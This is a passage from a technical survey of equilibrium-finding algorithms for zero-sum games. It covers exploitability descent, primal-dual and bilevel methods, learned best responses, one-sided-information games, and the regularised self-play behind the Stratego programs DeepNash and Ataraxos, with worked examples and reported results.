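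Those experiments first compared average policies, using tabular logits. In a biased rock-paper-scissors, NeuRD's average policy approached the equilibrium, while the average under softmax policy gradient stopped improving short of it. Stopping short is worse than cycling because averaging does not fix it. In a harder version, the payoffs changed twice during training, at intervals of 1,000 iterations. NeuRD's NashConv fell in each phase, while that of softmax policy gradient levelled off. NeuRD also came closer to equilibrium in Leduc poker, and did so faster, when both algorithms used counterfactual values and the same set of step sizes.

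Hennes and colleagues ran their neural network tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel with hidden bids. They trained 40 randomly initialised networks per algorithm and reversed the sign of all payoffs every 330,000 iterations, so that each player suddenly had to play for the opposite goal. NeuRD reached a lower NashConv than softmax policy gradient in all three games, got there faster, and depended less on the strength of the entropy penalty. Every run used this penalty to make the latest policy converge, because averaging the networks was too complex. Both update rules therefore had help against cycling.

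## Exploitability descent: taking gradients against a best response

Players who follow their own gradients in matching pennies go in circles, because each one reacts to a policy that the opponent is about to change. In exploitability descent, each player instead takes the gradient against an opponent who plays a best response to that player's current policy. In the coordinates of the previous section, where *x* is twice player 1's probability of heads minus one, player 2's best response to a positive *x* is to play tails. Player 1 then earns −*x*, so the gradient is −1. With steps of 0.1, the players go from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.1) and then to (0.2, 0), and exploitability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. It never exceeds 0.1 after that, because the players only step back and forth across the equilibrium, and smaller steps shrink this movement.

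The circling stops because player 1 now climbs −|*x*|, the payoff that *x* guarantees, which does not change as player 2 learns. The hard part is now computing or approximating a best response at every step.

### The equilibrium as a saddle point

In sequence form, player 1 chooses a vector *x* to maximise $x^\top A y$, and player 2 chooses a vector *y* to minimise it. Both vectors must be non-negative and satisfy the linear constraints on sequence weights, $E_1 x = e_1$ and $E_2 y = e_2$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that with a single player these are the Bellman flow constraints of reinforcement learning, which require the probability flowing out of each situation to equal the probability flowing in.

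An equilibrium is a saddle point of this problem, where neither player can improve by moving alone. The NashConv of any pair (*x*, *y*) is

$$\max_u u^\top A y - \min_v x^\top A v,$$

with *u* and *v* ranging over the players' legal vectors. Optimisation theorists call this quantity the duality gap.

A best response also has a second description, in terms of values instead of policies. Give each of red's information states a number *p*, and require that number to be at least as large as what each action there earns, including the number of the information state that follows. Against the blue policy used earlier (heads 0.5, tails 0.2, opt out 0.3), the conditions are

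$$p_{\text{root}} \ge 0.7,\quad p_{\text{root}} \ge p_{\text{coin}},\quad p_{\text{coin}} \ge -0.3,\quad p_{\text{coin}} \ge 0.3.$$

The smallest possible $p_{\text{root}}$ is 0.7, the value from the backward pass. Minimising $p_{\text{root}}$ over blue's policy as well gives blue's equilibrium policy in a single linear programme. The programme's dual variables give the other player's equilibrium policy, as *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes.

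### A primal-dual algorithm step by step

General linear programming solvers cannot handle the largest games, so researchers use gradient steps on the saddle point instead. A plain gradient step usually produces a vector that violates the linear constraints, and the program then has to find the nearest vector that satisfies them. In a one-move game, this projection takes time proportional to the number of actions. For sequence-form vectors, it is a hard problem in itself, and the program would have to solve it at every step.

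Dohmatob (2015), in *A Simple Numerically Stable Primal-Dual Algorithm for Computing Nash-Equilibria in Sequential Games*, avoids the projection by turning the linear conditions into prices. His objective is

$$x^\top A y - p^\top(E_1 x - e_1) + q^\top(E_2 y - e_2),$$

where player 1 controls *x* and *q*, and player 2 controls *y* and *p*. If player 1's weights at an information state add up to too much, player 2 raises the price *p* there until the excess stops paying. The only remaining restriction is that *x* and *y* be non-negative, so the program can simply replace negative entries with zero, which is called clipping. Each iteration uses a step size λ and has five parts.

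1. Player 2 takes a trial step. The vector *y* moves by $-\lambda(A^\top x + E_2^\top q)$, with clipping, and *p* moves by $\lambda(E_1 x - e_1)$.
2. Player 1 responds to the trial point. The vector *x* moves by $\lambda(Ay - E_1^\top p)$, with clipping.
3. Player 1 also adjusts the prices *q* by $\lambda(E_2 y - e_2)$.
4. Player 2 corrects the trial step by the change that player 1 has just made. Apart from clipping, *y* and *p* end up where they would have gone had player 2 known player 1's new position.
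5. The program adds the changes in all four vectors to a running total *v*. It stops after *k* iterations if the length of *v*, divided by λ*k*, is below the tolerance ε.

The correction in part 4 is a form of the extra-gradient look-ahead. In unconstrained matching pennies with a step of 0.1, the players move from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.416, 0.158), which matches the extra-gradient result to three decimal places.

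The stopping rule uses the same cancellation that made averages converge in matching pennies. The total *v* is the distance between the current point and the start, so dividing it by λ*k* gives the average gradient over the run, apart from clipping. The players never end up farther from equilibrium than their starting distance $d_0$, so *v* is never longer than $2d_0$. Dohmatob sets λ to 1/‖*K*‖, where *K* is the matrix that combines *A*, $E_1$ and $E_2$ and ‖*K*‖ is its largest singular value. The algorithm therefore stops after at most

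$$\frac{2 d_0 \lVert K\rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

iterations. A tenfold gain in precision costs ten times as many iterations, compared with a hundred times as many under the usual bound for CFR. The guarantee holds for averages over the iterations, and ε measures the leftover gradient, which is related to exploitability but is not the same number.

In Kuhn poker, Dohmatob's method reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 1,500 iterations. The resulting policies give player 1 an expected payoff of −0.05555, compared with an exact value of −1/18. Their weights violated the linear conditions by up to 0.00006, since the method enforces those conditions only in the limit. Dohmatob's other test was a random one-move game with 1,000 actions per player, so the method's performance on large poker games remained unknown. He notes that the payoff matrix of Texas hold'em can have 10^14 rows, though most entries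 are zero. The number of steps in an earlier method by Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but that method uses projections, and the constant factor in its step count can be arbitrarily large when a game is badly conditioned.

### Differentiating through a best response

The same problem can also be written in two levels. The outer level chooses a policy *x* to maximise the payoff it guarantees, and the inner level finds the opponent's best response *y*\*(*x*). Problems of this shape are called bilevel. If *f* is the outer player's payoff, the chain rule gives

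$$\frac{d}{dx} f(x, y^*(x)) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}.$$

In a zero-sum game the last term is zero, so the outer player can treat the opponent's best response as fixed and doesn't have to work out how it shifts when *x* changes, which could take a lot of computation. The opponent has already minimised *f* over *y*, so either *f* is flat in *y* at that point or the opponent is at a limit, such as always laying tails, and stays there when *x* changes slightly.

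This is Danskin's theorem, from 1966. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that it also covers ties. If several responses are equally good, the function has a kink there, like −|*x*| at zero, and its slope in each direction comes from the response that is best for the opponent in that direction. The theorem requires that the opponent's set of available policies not depend on *x*. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives a counterexample without this condition, in which *y* maximises −*y*² + *y* + 2*x* + 2 but must be at least −*x*. At *x* = −1 the constraint binds, and the true slope is 3, while Danskin's formula gives 2. Poker and Stratego meet the condition because one side's policy never changes which policies the other side may choose.

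The reaction term matters when the two levels have different objectives. Suppose a leader earns *y* − *x*²/2, and a follower chooses *y* to maximise *xy* − *y*²/2, so the follower's best response is *y* = *x*. A leader who treats *y* as fixed computes a slope of −*x*, moves to *x* = 0 and earns 0. Including the reaction term adds 1 to the slope, so the leader moves to *x* = 1 and earns 1/2. If the leader's payoff were instead the negative of the follower's, the reaction term would be (*y* − *x*) × 1, which is zero at the best response *y* = *x*.

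In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and followers respond. Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, likewise split the leader's gradient into a direct part and an indirect part that comes through the follower's response. The standard way to compute the indirect part is to differentiate the follower's optimality condition. According to *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025), this requires second derivatives and matrix inversions, which take too much time and memory for policies with many parameters.

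In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026), the inner level is a two-player game, and the outer level has its own objective, which depends on the game's equilibrium. The inner game includes a penalty that makes the equilibrium policies unique, because a game can have many equilibria and the outer objective could otherwise take several values for the same outer variable *x*.

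Regularisation can also bring back the reaction term in a zero-sum game. If the responder maximises its payoff plus an entropy bonus but the outer player's payoff omits the bonus, the two no longer optimise the same quantity. The resulting error is small when the bonus is small. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) uses this approach in games where both players see the state. An inner loop improves the responder on a slightly regularised payoff, then the outer player takes one step on the plain payoff. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-11/2}$ iterations, so halving the error can take about 45 times as many. The guarantee covers only the best policy found during the run.

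### Exploitability descent

Lockhart and colleagues applied this idea to games with hidden information in 2019. Their algorithm, exploitability descent, uses the best-response pass from fictitious play but replaces the averaging with a gradient step.

```
start from any policies π_1 and π_2
repeat for t = 1, 2, ...
    b_2 = best response to π_1
    b_1 = best response to π_2
    for each player i and each information state s of player i
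        q(s, ·) = value of each action at s, with player i following π_i
                  and the opponent following the best response to π_i
        π_i(s)  = gradient step of size α_t from π_i(s) along q(s, ·),
                  then back to valid probabilities
```

The theorem on the policy gradient in the worst case extends Danskin's result to parameterised policies. It shows that the ordinary policy gradient, computed against a best response, is a generalised gradient of the payoff that the policy guarantees. The gradient is generalised because this payoff can have kinks, where any weighted average of the slopes on either side counts as a gradient. In a two-player zero-sum game, the current payoffs cancel in NashConv, leaving one term that depends only on player 1's policy and another that depends only on player 2's. Both players therefore descend on NashConv if they follow these gradients.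 As with any gradient method, a neural network may end up at a local optimum.

For tabular policies Lockhart and colleagues prove a finite-time bound, but only for one version of the algorithm. In this version the values are counterfactual, the step size is $\alpha_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, and each update ends by projecting onto the nearest valid probabilities. After *T* steps, at least one of player *i*'s policies so far guarantees a payoff within

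$$\frac{|S_i|}{T}\left(\sqrt{T} + \left(\sqrt{T} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)|A_i|\,\Delta^2\right)$$

of the game's value, where $|S_i|$ is the number of the player's information states, $|A_i|$ the number of actions and Δ the range of payoffs.

The proof has two steps. First, an equilibrium policy would earn at least the value of the game against every best response, so the player's average payoff is at least that value minus the average regret. Second, because the opponent plays a best response at each step, the player's payoff at that step is what its current policy guarantees, and the highest of these payoffs is at least the average. The program already computes a best response at every step, so it can record the policy with the highest guarantee.

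The guarantee applies only to the best policy, not the last one. The bound is also very loose. For Kuhn poker, it guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 only after about 390 million steps.

The version with Q-values has no such guarantee. Lockhart and colleagues originally proved one from the 2018 theorems of Srinivasan and colleagues, but the correction to those theorems leaves a constant error in the bound. Computing Q-values also requires dividing by the probability that the opponent brings play to an information state, and best responses often avoid whole branches of the game. If red usually rigs the game, blue's best response is to opt out, so red never gets to choose a coin. The Q-values for that choice are then zero divided by zero, while the counterfactual values are zero and leave the policy there unchanged. This may be why progress stalled with Q-values in early experiments by Lockhart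 and colleagues.

The reported exploitability descent experiments use counterfactual values and softmax policies, a combination for which the paper gives no finite-time bound. This combination also keeps the factor π(*a*) that NeuRD removes. Without that factor, exploitability descent would be CFR with the multiplicative-weights rule, played against a best response, and that algorithm has a guarantee.

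The test games were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a version of Liar's Dice with one die per player, and four-card Goofspiel with hidden bids. With tabular policies, exploitability descent converged about as fast as fictitious play and CFR. It was evaluated on its current policy, not on an average as they were. For the neural version, Lockhart and colleagues trained one network for both players, with an input of 11 to 52 bits describing the cards or dice and the bids. NashConv fell more erratically, but in two of the four games the network came closer to equilibrium than any tabular algorithm in the same number of iterations. This is probably because the network applies what it learns from one information state to similar ones. The curves show the best settings from a sweep over network sizes, learning rates and weight penalties, which favours the network somewhat.

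In Leduc poker the neural version reached an exploitability of 0.08 after about 100,000 iterations, while neural fictitious self-play needed about a million. But each step of exploitability descent takes far more computation, because it evaluates the network at every information state and traverses the whole game tree to find exact best responses, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns from sampled games. These steps are feasible in Leduc poker, but computing even one is infeasible in Stratego.

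### Learned best responses

An obvious way to save the tree pass is to train a second network as the responder. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, minimise

$$\phi(x, y) = \sum_i \left[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\right],$$

where *x* holds everyone's policies, $y_i$ is a candidate response for player *i* and $u_i$ is that player's payoff. If every $y_i$ is a best response, φ equals NashConv. The policies try to lower φ while the responses try to raise it.

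If the policy and the learned response each take one gradient step at a time, the method fails on matching pennies. Player 1's policy moves by η*y*, where *y* is now the learned response, and the response moves by −η*x*. These are the equations of the outward spiral, with the responder in place of player 2. When *x* passes zero, the best response jumps from always tails to always heads, but a learned response has to move gradually from one to the other, and meanwhile it keeps pushing *x* in the wrong direction. Martin and Sandholm call this relearning, and their two variants are designed to avoid it.

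In the first variant, the responder takes the current policies as input and returns a response for each player. It can learn to return tails when *x* is positive and heads when *x* is negative, so it does not have to relearn when *x* changes sign. The policies follow the total derivative of φ, including its path through the responder. By Danskin's theorem, that path contributes nothing when the response is exact. When the response is inexact, the path does contribute, and it can draw the players towards policies where the responder makes mistakes. If a policy is a neural network, the responder has to take all of its weights as input, which becomes difficult for large networks.

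The second variant keeps a set of candidate responses for each player, ten in the experiments, and updates the policies against whichever currently does best. Matching pennies needs only two candidates, one that always plays heads and one that always plays tails. Martin and Sandholm first trained only the best candidate, but in some games one candidate then beat the others everywhere, so the others were never trained and the method reduced to simultaneous gradient steps. They fixed this by training all the candidates with weights based on rank, from 1 for the best of ten to 0.1 for the worst.

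They tested both variants against about ten other gradient methods, including extra-gradient and optimistic steps, with 64 runs per game. Several games had continuous actions, such as one in which a defender places guards on a square and an attacker picks a point. Another test trained image generators against discriminators. Both variants converged fastest on matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and two-player Kuhn poker. In Shapley's game, a 3×3 game that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play cycles, both converged and all the other methods diverged. The tests also included three-player games such as three-player Kuhn poker, a setting where Ganzfried also descends on exploitability.

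Only the Kuhn games have several moves with hidden information, and both are small. Martin and Sandholm also left out CFR and its relatives, which may do better in these games, because those methods do not carry over to continuous actions. The experiments therefore show that a learned responder can replace an exact one in small games, but they provide little evidence about how much computation it would need in large ones.

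Their analysis shows how much the responder may lag. If the step sizes $\nu_t$ add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and the responder falls short of a true best response by $\varepsilon_t$ at step *t*, the policies converge to an equilibrium provided that

$$\sum_t \nu_t\,\varepsilon_t < \infty.$$

With step sizes of 1/*t*, the result allows a shortfall that also shrinks like 1/*t*, but not a constant one, however small. It also requires exploitability to be convex in the policy, which is true in sequence form for two-player zero-sum games but not for the softmax policies in the Kuhn experiments. Martin and Sandholm leave a general convergence proof open.

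With imperfect responses, φ can only understate NashConv, so a lagging responder also makes progress look better than it is. The usual precaution is to train the responder faster than the policy. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to single-agent learning, where one part of the system leads and another follows. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies leader-and-follower gradient rules and links the points they reach in zero-sum games to Nash equilibria.

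### Games in which only one player has a secret

For some games, the tree can be made much smaller. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games in which chance picks one of *I* possible payoffs at the start and reveals it to only one player, the informed player. Both players see everything else, including each other's moves. The uninformed player holds a belief *p*, a probability for each payoff, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the informed player's actions. The informed player also knows this belief, and each of their actions changes the position and can reveal information about the payoff.

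Suppose an American football offence has secretly chosen a run or a throw, and the defence considers both equally likely. The offence can open with move *a* or move *b*. It plays *a* with probability 0.8 if it has planned a run and 0.2 if it has planned a throw. After *a*, the defence's belief in a run rises to 0.8, and after *b* it falls to 0.2. If the offence played *a* with the same probability in both cases, the belief would stay at 0.5.

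Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing how to split the belief. Let $\tilde V(p)$ be the informed player's expected loss when the next action gives nothing away. By splitting *p* into beliefs $p^k$ with probabilities $\lambda^k$, which must average to *p*, the informed player can achieve the loss

$$V(p) = \min \sum_k \lambda^k\, \tilde V(p^k).$$

This replaces $\tilde V$ with the largest convex function that lies below it. Where $\tilde V$ is already convex, the informed player does best to reveal nothing. Splitting into *I* beliefs is always enough, and Ghimire and colleagues use this to prove that the informed player needs at most *I* different actions at any point, even if the set of possible actions is infinite.

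This calculation lets the uninformed player respond after seeing the informed player's next action, so it does not yield a policy for the uninformed player. For that, Ghimire and colleagues use a dual game. Instead of a belief, its state is a vector $\hat p$ with one benchmark loss for each payoff type, and the informed player now chooses the type. If $J_i$ is the loss that type *i* actually suffers, the uninformed player minimises the largest of the differences $\hat p_i - J_i$, so that no type does much better than its benchmark. The value of the dual game is the convex conjugate of the original one,

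$$V^*(\hat p) = \max_p \left[p^\top \hat p - V(p)\right].$$

If the benchmarks are set to the slope of *V* at the true starting belief, the uninformed player's best policy in the dual game is also an equilibrium policy in the original game. The benchmarks resemble the fixed payoffs in the gadget games that poker search programs use, since both protect a player without assuming how the opponent reached that point in the game. The uninformed player needs at most *I* + 1 actions at any point.

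For $K$ time steps and $U$ actions per player, the tree shrinks from $U^{2K}$ paths to $I^K$ for the informed player and $(I+1)^K$ for the other. In the football example, each side has eleven players who accelerate freely on a plane, and tackles gradually slow them down. The game has ten time steps. With just ten values per component of acceleration, the full tree would have about $10^{440}$ paths. With two secret plays ($I = 2$), the reduced trees have 1,024 and 59,049. The program built both reduced trees in full, differentiated the payoff through them, and ran a smoothed form of gradient descent for one side and ascent for the other. This took 30 minutes on a laptop.

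In the solution, the offence hides its play for half a second before committing, compared with the roughly one second that coaching analyses estimate. No exact solution of the football game exists, and Ghimire and colleagues could only estimate the exploitability of theirs. For an exact check they used Hexner's game, where a player who knows which of two targets is the right one tries to get closer to it than a pursuer does. In the known equilibrium, the player heads for a point between the targets and turns towards the real one at 0.5 seconds. A version of their method that learns values with a neural network also produced this deception, but with the turn at 0.60 seconds on average.

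They also gave the reduced action sets to standard policy gradient programs, which did well on Hexner's game. With a grid of 100 actions instead, two policy gradient methods, PPO and magnetic mirror descent, did not come close to the equilibrium. R-NaD, the regularised method behind a strong Stratego program, did better. Ghimire and colleagues note that this contradicts the findings of Rudolph and colleagues, and explain it by arguing that policy gradients struggle when the equilibrium gives all but a few actions probability zero.

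The theory requires deterministic movement, because an informed player who cannot predict the next position cannot steer the belief precisely. It also requires that, if neither player had a secret, the order in which they chose at each instant would not matter. Most forms of poker break the first requirement because chance deals new cards during play. Both players in poker also have secrets. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that poker-style solvers are intractable on games of continuous movement.

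### Best-response values without the full tree

When both players have private information, an algorithm can still limit its work to situations that the current policies reach. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) keeps one policy per player and, like exploitability descent, evaluates it against an opponent who plays a best response. Each iteration follows the current policies from the start of the game and records the distribution over hidden states and histories at every time step. Working back from the last step, it solves a linear programme at each step to find an improved rule for each player, given the worst-case value of what the player will do later. It mixes the new rule into the old one with a small weight and adds some random exploration, because information states that the policies never reach would otherwise drop out of the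 calculation.

Small mixing steps, like small gradient steps, help avoid overshooting, which a full switch to the improved rule could cause. Escudie and colleagues prove convergence to equilibrium under conditions on the step sizes, the noise and the accuracy of the local solutions. They compare the method with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and with point-based value iteration, which approximates the value of the game at a growing set of sampled distributions. The table shows the approximate ε of the ε-Nash equilibrium that each method found.

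| Game | Time steps | Conservative policy iteration | Point-based value iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, repeated | 50 | 0 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Recycling | 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Recycling | 100 | 0.68 | out of time | 2 |

In these four cases CFR+ took between 2.5 and 5 times as long as conservative policy iteration, although the CFR+ time includes a separate calculation of exploitability, which the other method obtains with almost no extra computation. Point-based value iteration found better policies in the two ten-step games but took longer, and it did not finish the long ones. The advantage at 100 steps is only relative, because the value of that game is about 4.9 and an error of 0.68 is still large. Every iteration also solves linear programmes for both players, which Escudie and colleagues name as a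 limit on larger games. For those games they suggest replacing the programmes with iterative approximations and the stored values with neural networks.

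## Stratego: self-play with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

Exploitability descent needs a best response at every step, which nobody can compute in Stratego. Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) instead uses ordinary self-play in a modified game, where players are penalised for moving away from a reference policy. This penalty makes their updates converge to a single fixed point. The fixed point is not quite an equilibrium of the original game, so the algorithm makes it the new reference policy and starts again. Perolat and colleagues presented the theory in the same paper as their recurrence result, and DeepMind based its 2022 Stratego program, DeepNash, on it.

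### The change to the reward

In a one-move game, let $\mu$ be the reference policy and λ the strength of the penalty. When the players choose actions $a_i$ and $a_{-i}$, player *i* receives

$$r_i(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)} + \lambda \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\mu_{-i}(a_{-i})},$$

where $r_i(a)$ is the original payoff. A player pays for choosing an action that they now play more often than the reference policy does, and earns a bonus for choosing one that they play less often. The last term passes the opponent's charges to player *i*, so the game stays zero-sum.

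Suppose the reference policy plays heads and tails with equal probability, λ is 0.2, and player 1 plays heads with probability 0.8. The penalty for heads is 0.2 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.094, and tails earns a bonus of 0.183. The average penalty is 0.039, which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. As the probability of tails approaches zero, the bonus for playing it grows without limit, so no action's probability reaches zero.

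In a game with several moves, the same penalty applies at every decision. The recurrence theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the actions, but the penalty makes them depend on the policies too, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Why the circles close

A quadratic penalty makes the effect easy to calculate. In matching pennies, with *x* and *y* running from −1 to 1 as before, let each player pay λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference policy (0, 0). The gradient steps become

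$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(y_t - \lambda x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta(x_t + \lambda y_t),$$

and each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2.$$

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.970, compared with 1.01 for the plain steps. From (0.4, 0.2), the players move to (0.412, 0.156), and the squared distance falls from 0.200 to 0.194. The players still rotate, but the penalty pulls them inwards faster than the step error pushes them out.

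This works only if the step size η is less than 2λ/(1 + λ²), which keeps the factor below 1. The limit is 0.385 for λ = 0.2 and 0.04 for λ = 0.02, so a weaker penalty needs smaller steps, roughly in proportion.

Perolat and colleagues prove the corresponding result for games with hidden information, using the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. They track a weighted sum, over information states, of the KL divergence from an equilibrium to the current policies. Without the change to the reward, this sum stays constant in a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, so the players never get closer to that equilibrium. Changing the reward makes a similar sum, measured from the equilibrium of the changed game, shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

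That rate holds when each penalty is divided by the probability that the opponent and chance bring play to the information state. A learning program would have to estimate that probability, and the penalty becomes very large when the probability is small. In two-player zero-sum games, the simpler reward above avoids the division, but the exponent in the rate is then multiplied by the smallest such probability during learning. Convergence can therefore be very slow if some situations come up rarely.

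### The bias, and how resetting the reference policy removes it

In matching pennies the reference policy (0, 0) happened to be the equilibrium. Usually it is not, and the penalty then pulls the fixed point away from the equilibrium. Take a version of the game in which player 1 wins 0.25 for two heads and 2.25 for two tails, and loses 0.75 if the coins differ. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$(x-0.5)(y-0.5),$$

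and at equilibrium *x* = *y* = 0.5, which means that each player lays heads three times in four. Keep the quadratic penalty with λ = 0.2 and the reference policy at (0, 0). At the true equilibrium player 1's payoff is flat in *x*, but the penalty still rewards moving back towards 0, so player 1 leaves. The players come to rest where the slope of each player's payoff equals the slope of their penalty:

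$$y - 0.5 = 0.2x, \qquad 0.5 - x = 0.2y.$$

The solution is *x* = 0.385 and *y* = 0.577. Against this *y*, player 1's best response is to always play heads, which earns 0.038. Against this *x*, player 2's best response is also to always play heads, which earns 0.058. Exploitability is half the sum, 0.048, compared with 0.5 at the starting point (0, 0).

Now move the reference policy to (0.385, 0.577) and solve again, and then once more.

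| Round | Reference policy | Fixed point | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.385, 0.577) | 0.139 | 0.048 |
| 2 | (0.385, 0.577) | (0.510, 0.525) | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 3 | (0.510, 0.525) | (0.505, 0.499) | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Each round reduces the distance between the players' policies and the equilibrium to about a fifth of what it was. Exploitability falls less regularly because it also depends on the direction in which the policies differ from the equilibrium.

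A short argument explains why a reset never moves the players away from equilibrium. Call the reference policies ρ, the fixed point *z* and an equilibrium of the original game *e*. If each player in turn switched from *z* to their part of *e* while the other stayed put, their gains in the original game would add up to at least zero, since equilibrium policies guarantee the value of the game. But at *z* nobody gains by moving in the changed game, so the penalty must be holding them back, and moving from *z* towards *e* cannot also bring them closer to ρ. The angle at *z* in the triangle ρ, *z*, *e* is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras

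$$\lVert \rho - e\rVert^2 \ge \lVert \rho - z\rVert^2 + \lVert z - e\rVert^2.$$

In the first round of the example, this gives 0.5 = 0.481 + 0.019. The distance to *e* shrinks whenever the fixed point differs from the reference policy. If the two are the same, the penalty is flat there, so neither player can gain by changing policy in the original game either, and the players are at an equilibrium.

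In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this inequality for Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures that includes the squared distance and the KL divergence. They also show that the repeated resets converge to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues had proved convergence for the log-ratio penalty when every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, and conjectured that this condition is unnecessary. Poker does not meet this condition, as was also the case for the recurrence theorem. Both convergence proofs assume that the players reach the fixed point exactly before each reset, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, R-NaD's guarantee does not carry over to a neural network that only approximates the fixed point.

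Instead of resetting the reference policy, one can use a weaker penalty. In the example, solving once with λ = 0.02 and the reference policy at (0, 0) also gives an exploitability of 0.005, but it takes far more steps. With the best step size for each λ, covering 99% of the distance to the fixed point takes about 23,000 steps when λ is 0.02 and about 235 when it is 0.2, so three rounds at 0.2 take about 700.

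Perolat and colleagues tried both approaches with neural networks in Leduc poker, using Neural Replicator Dynamics for the updates. When they let the penalty decay from 1 to a fixed target, the best target was 0.05, which gave a NashConv of 0.10 (an exploitability of 0.05 chips per game), compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play. With low targets, training sometimes diverged. In the other experiment, they kept the penalty's strength constant and changed the reference policy every 75,000 steps, blending the old one into the new one over the first half of each period. Training then converged even with a very strong penalty, so the choice of strength mattered less.

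### DeepNash

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest to them, then the players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two ranks, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move. Each player has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em. Poker search programs account for every hand the opponent could hold, so the computation they need grows with this number. Stratego games also often last hundreds of moves and do not break up into small separate problems as poker hands do.

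DeepNash used a single neural network, without search, to choose the starting arrangement, the piece to move and the square to move it to, and to estimate the player's chances. Training repeated three steps.

1. The current network plays games against itself. The program adjusts the rewards with the log-ratio charge against a stored copy of the network, which is the reference policy.
2. Neural Replicator Dynamics updates the network towards the fixed point of the adjusted game.
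3. After a set number of updates, the program stores a newer copy of the network as the reference policy.

A softmax network never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, and the log-ratio penalty helps keep bad moves in the policy. A player who blunders on only 1% of moves will blunder at least once in 87% of 200-move games. DeepNash's developers therefore added a final phase of training that suppressed very unlikely actions, and a filter that removed the remaining ones during play and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. The convergence theory does not cover these hand-designed steps.

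Stratego's game tree is too large to calculate DeepNash's exploitability exactly. DeepNash's developers instead offered the convergence argument, examples of bluffing from its games, and results against other players. DeepMind (2022) described DeepNash's play as converging to a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy scores at least 50% on average against any opponent. The match results could not establish that DeepNash would do the same, because they covered only particular opponents, none of whom had trained to beat it.

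DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. On Gravon, an online games platform, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people in April 2022 and reached third place in both the yearly and the all-time rankings.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built the strongest later program, give several reasons to discount the Gravon result. Most strong players had left the platform by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know that they were playing a program or that its policy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where visitors could play DeepNash, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried. Even an equilibrium policy loses individual games, so this record does not prove that DeepNash was exploitable, but it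 fits poorly with a claim that DeepNash had mastered the game.

### Ataraxos: one reference policy and a shrinking penalty

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) presented Ataraxos, which beat the best human player by a wide margin. A revised version, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, adds other games and most of the detail below.

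Ataraxos never resets its reference policy. For moves, this policy picks a movable piece uniformly at random, then picks uniformly from that piece's legal moves. A separate network chooses the starting arrangement, and its penalty is an entropy bonus, which pulls it towards a uniform mixture. Both penalties introduce bias, so the program shrinks them during training. The updates have to shrink too, because with a weaker penalty, large steps send the players outwards again, as in the worked example. Ataraxos lowers the move network's learning rate on a fixed schedule and further limits each update with clipping and a penalty for leaving the policy that generated the games. The underlying update is magnetic mirror descent.

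Sokota and colleagues found that if they reduced the penalty too slowly, the program did not reach its full strength. If they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play lost its randomness, and it learned little more and was often easy to exploit. In tests that removed one component at a time, holding either the penalty or the learning rate constant made a clear difference to playing strength. Sokota and colleagues did not retune the remaining settings, so these tests understate how well the program could do without each component.

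The program trains only on moves whose estimated advantage is large, whether positive or negative. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and the final policy stronger, though Sokota and colleagues say the gain in strength still needs an explanation. Their simulator, which runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and plays millions of moves per second, also helped.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
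|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | reset repeatedly | fixed |
| Strength of the penalty | constant | shrinks during training |
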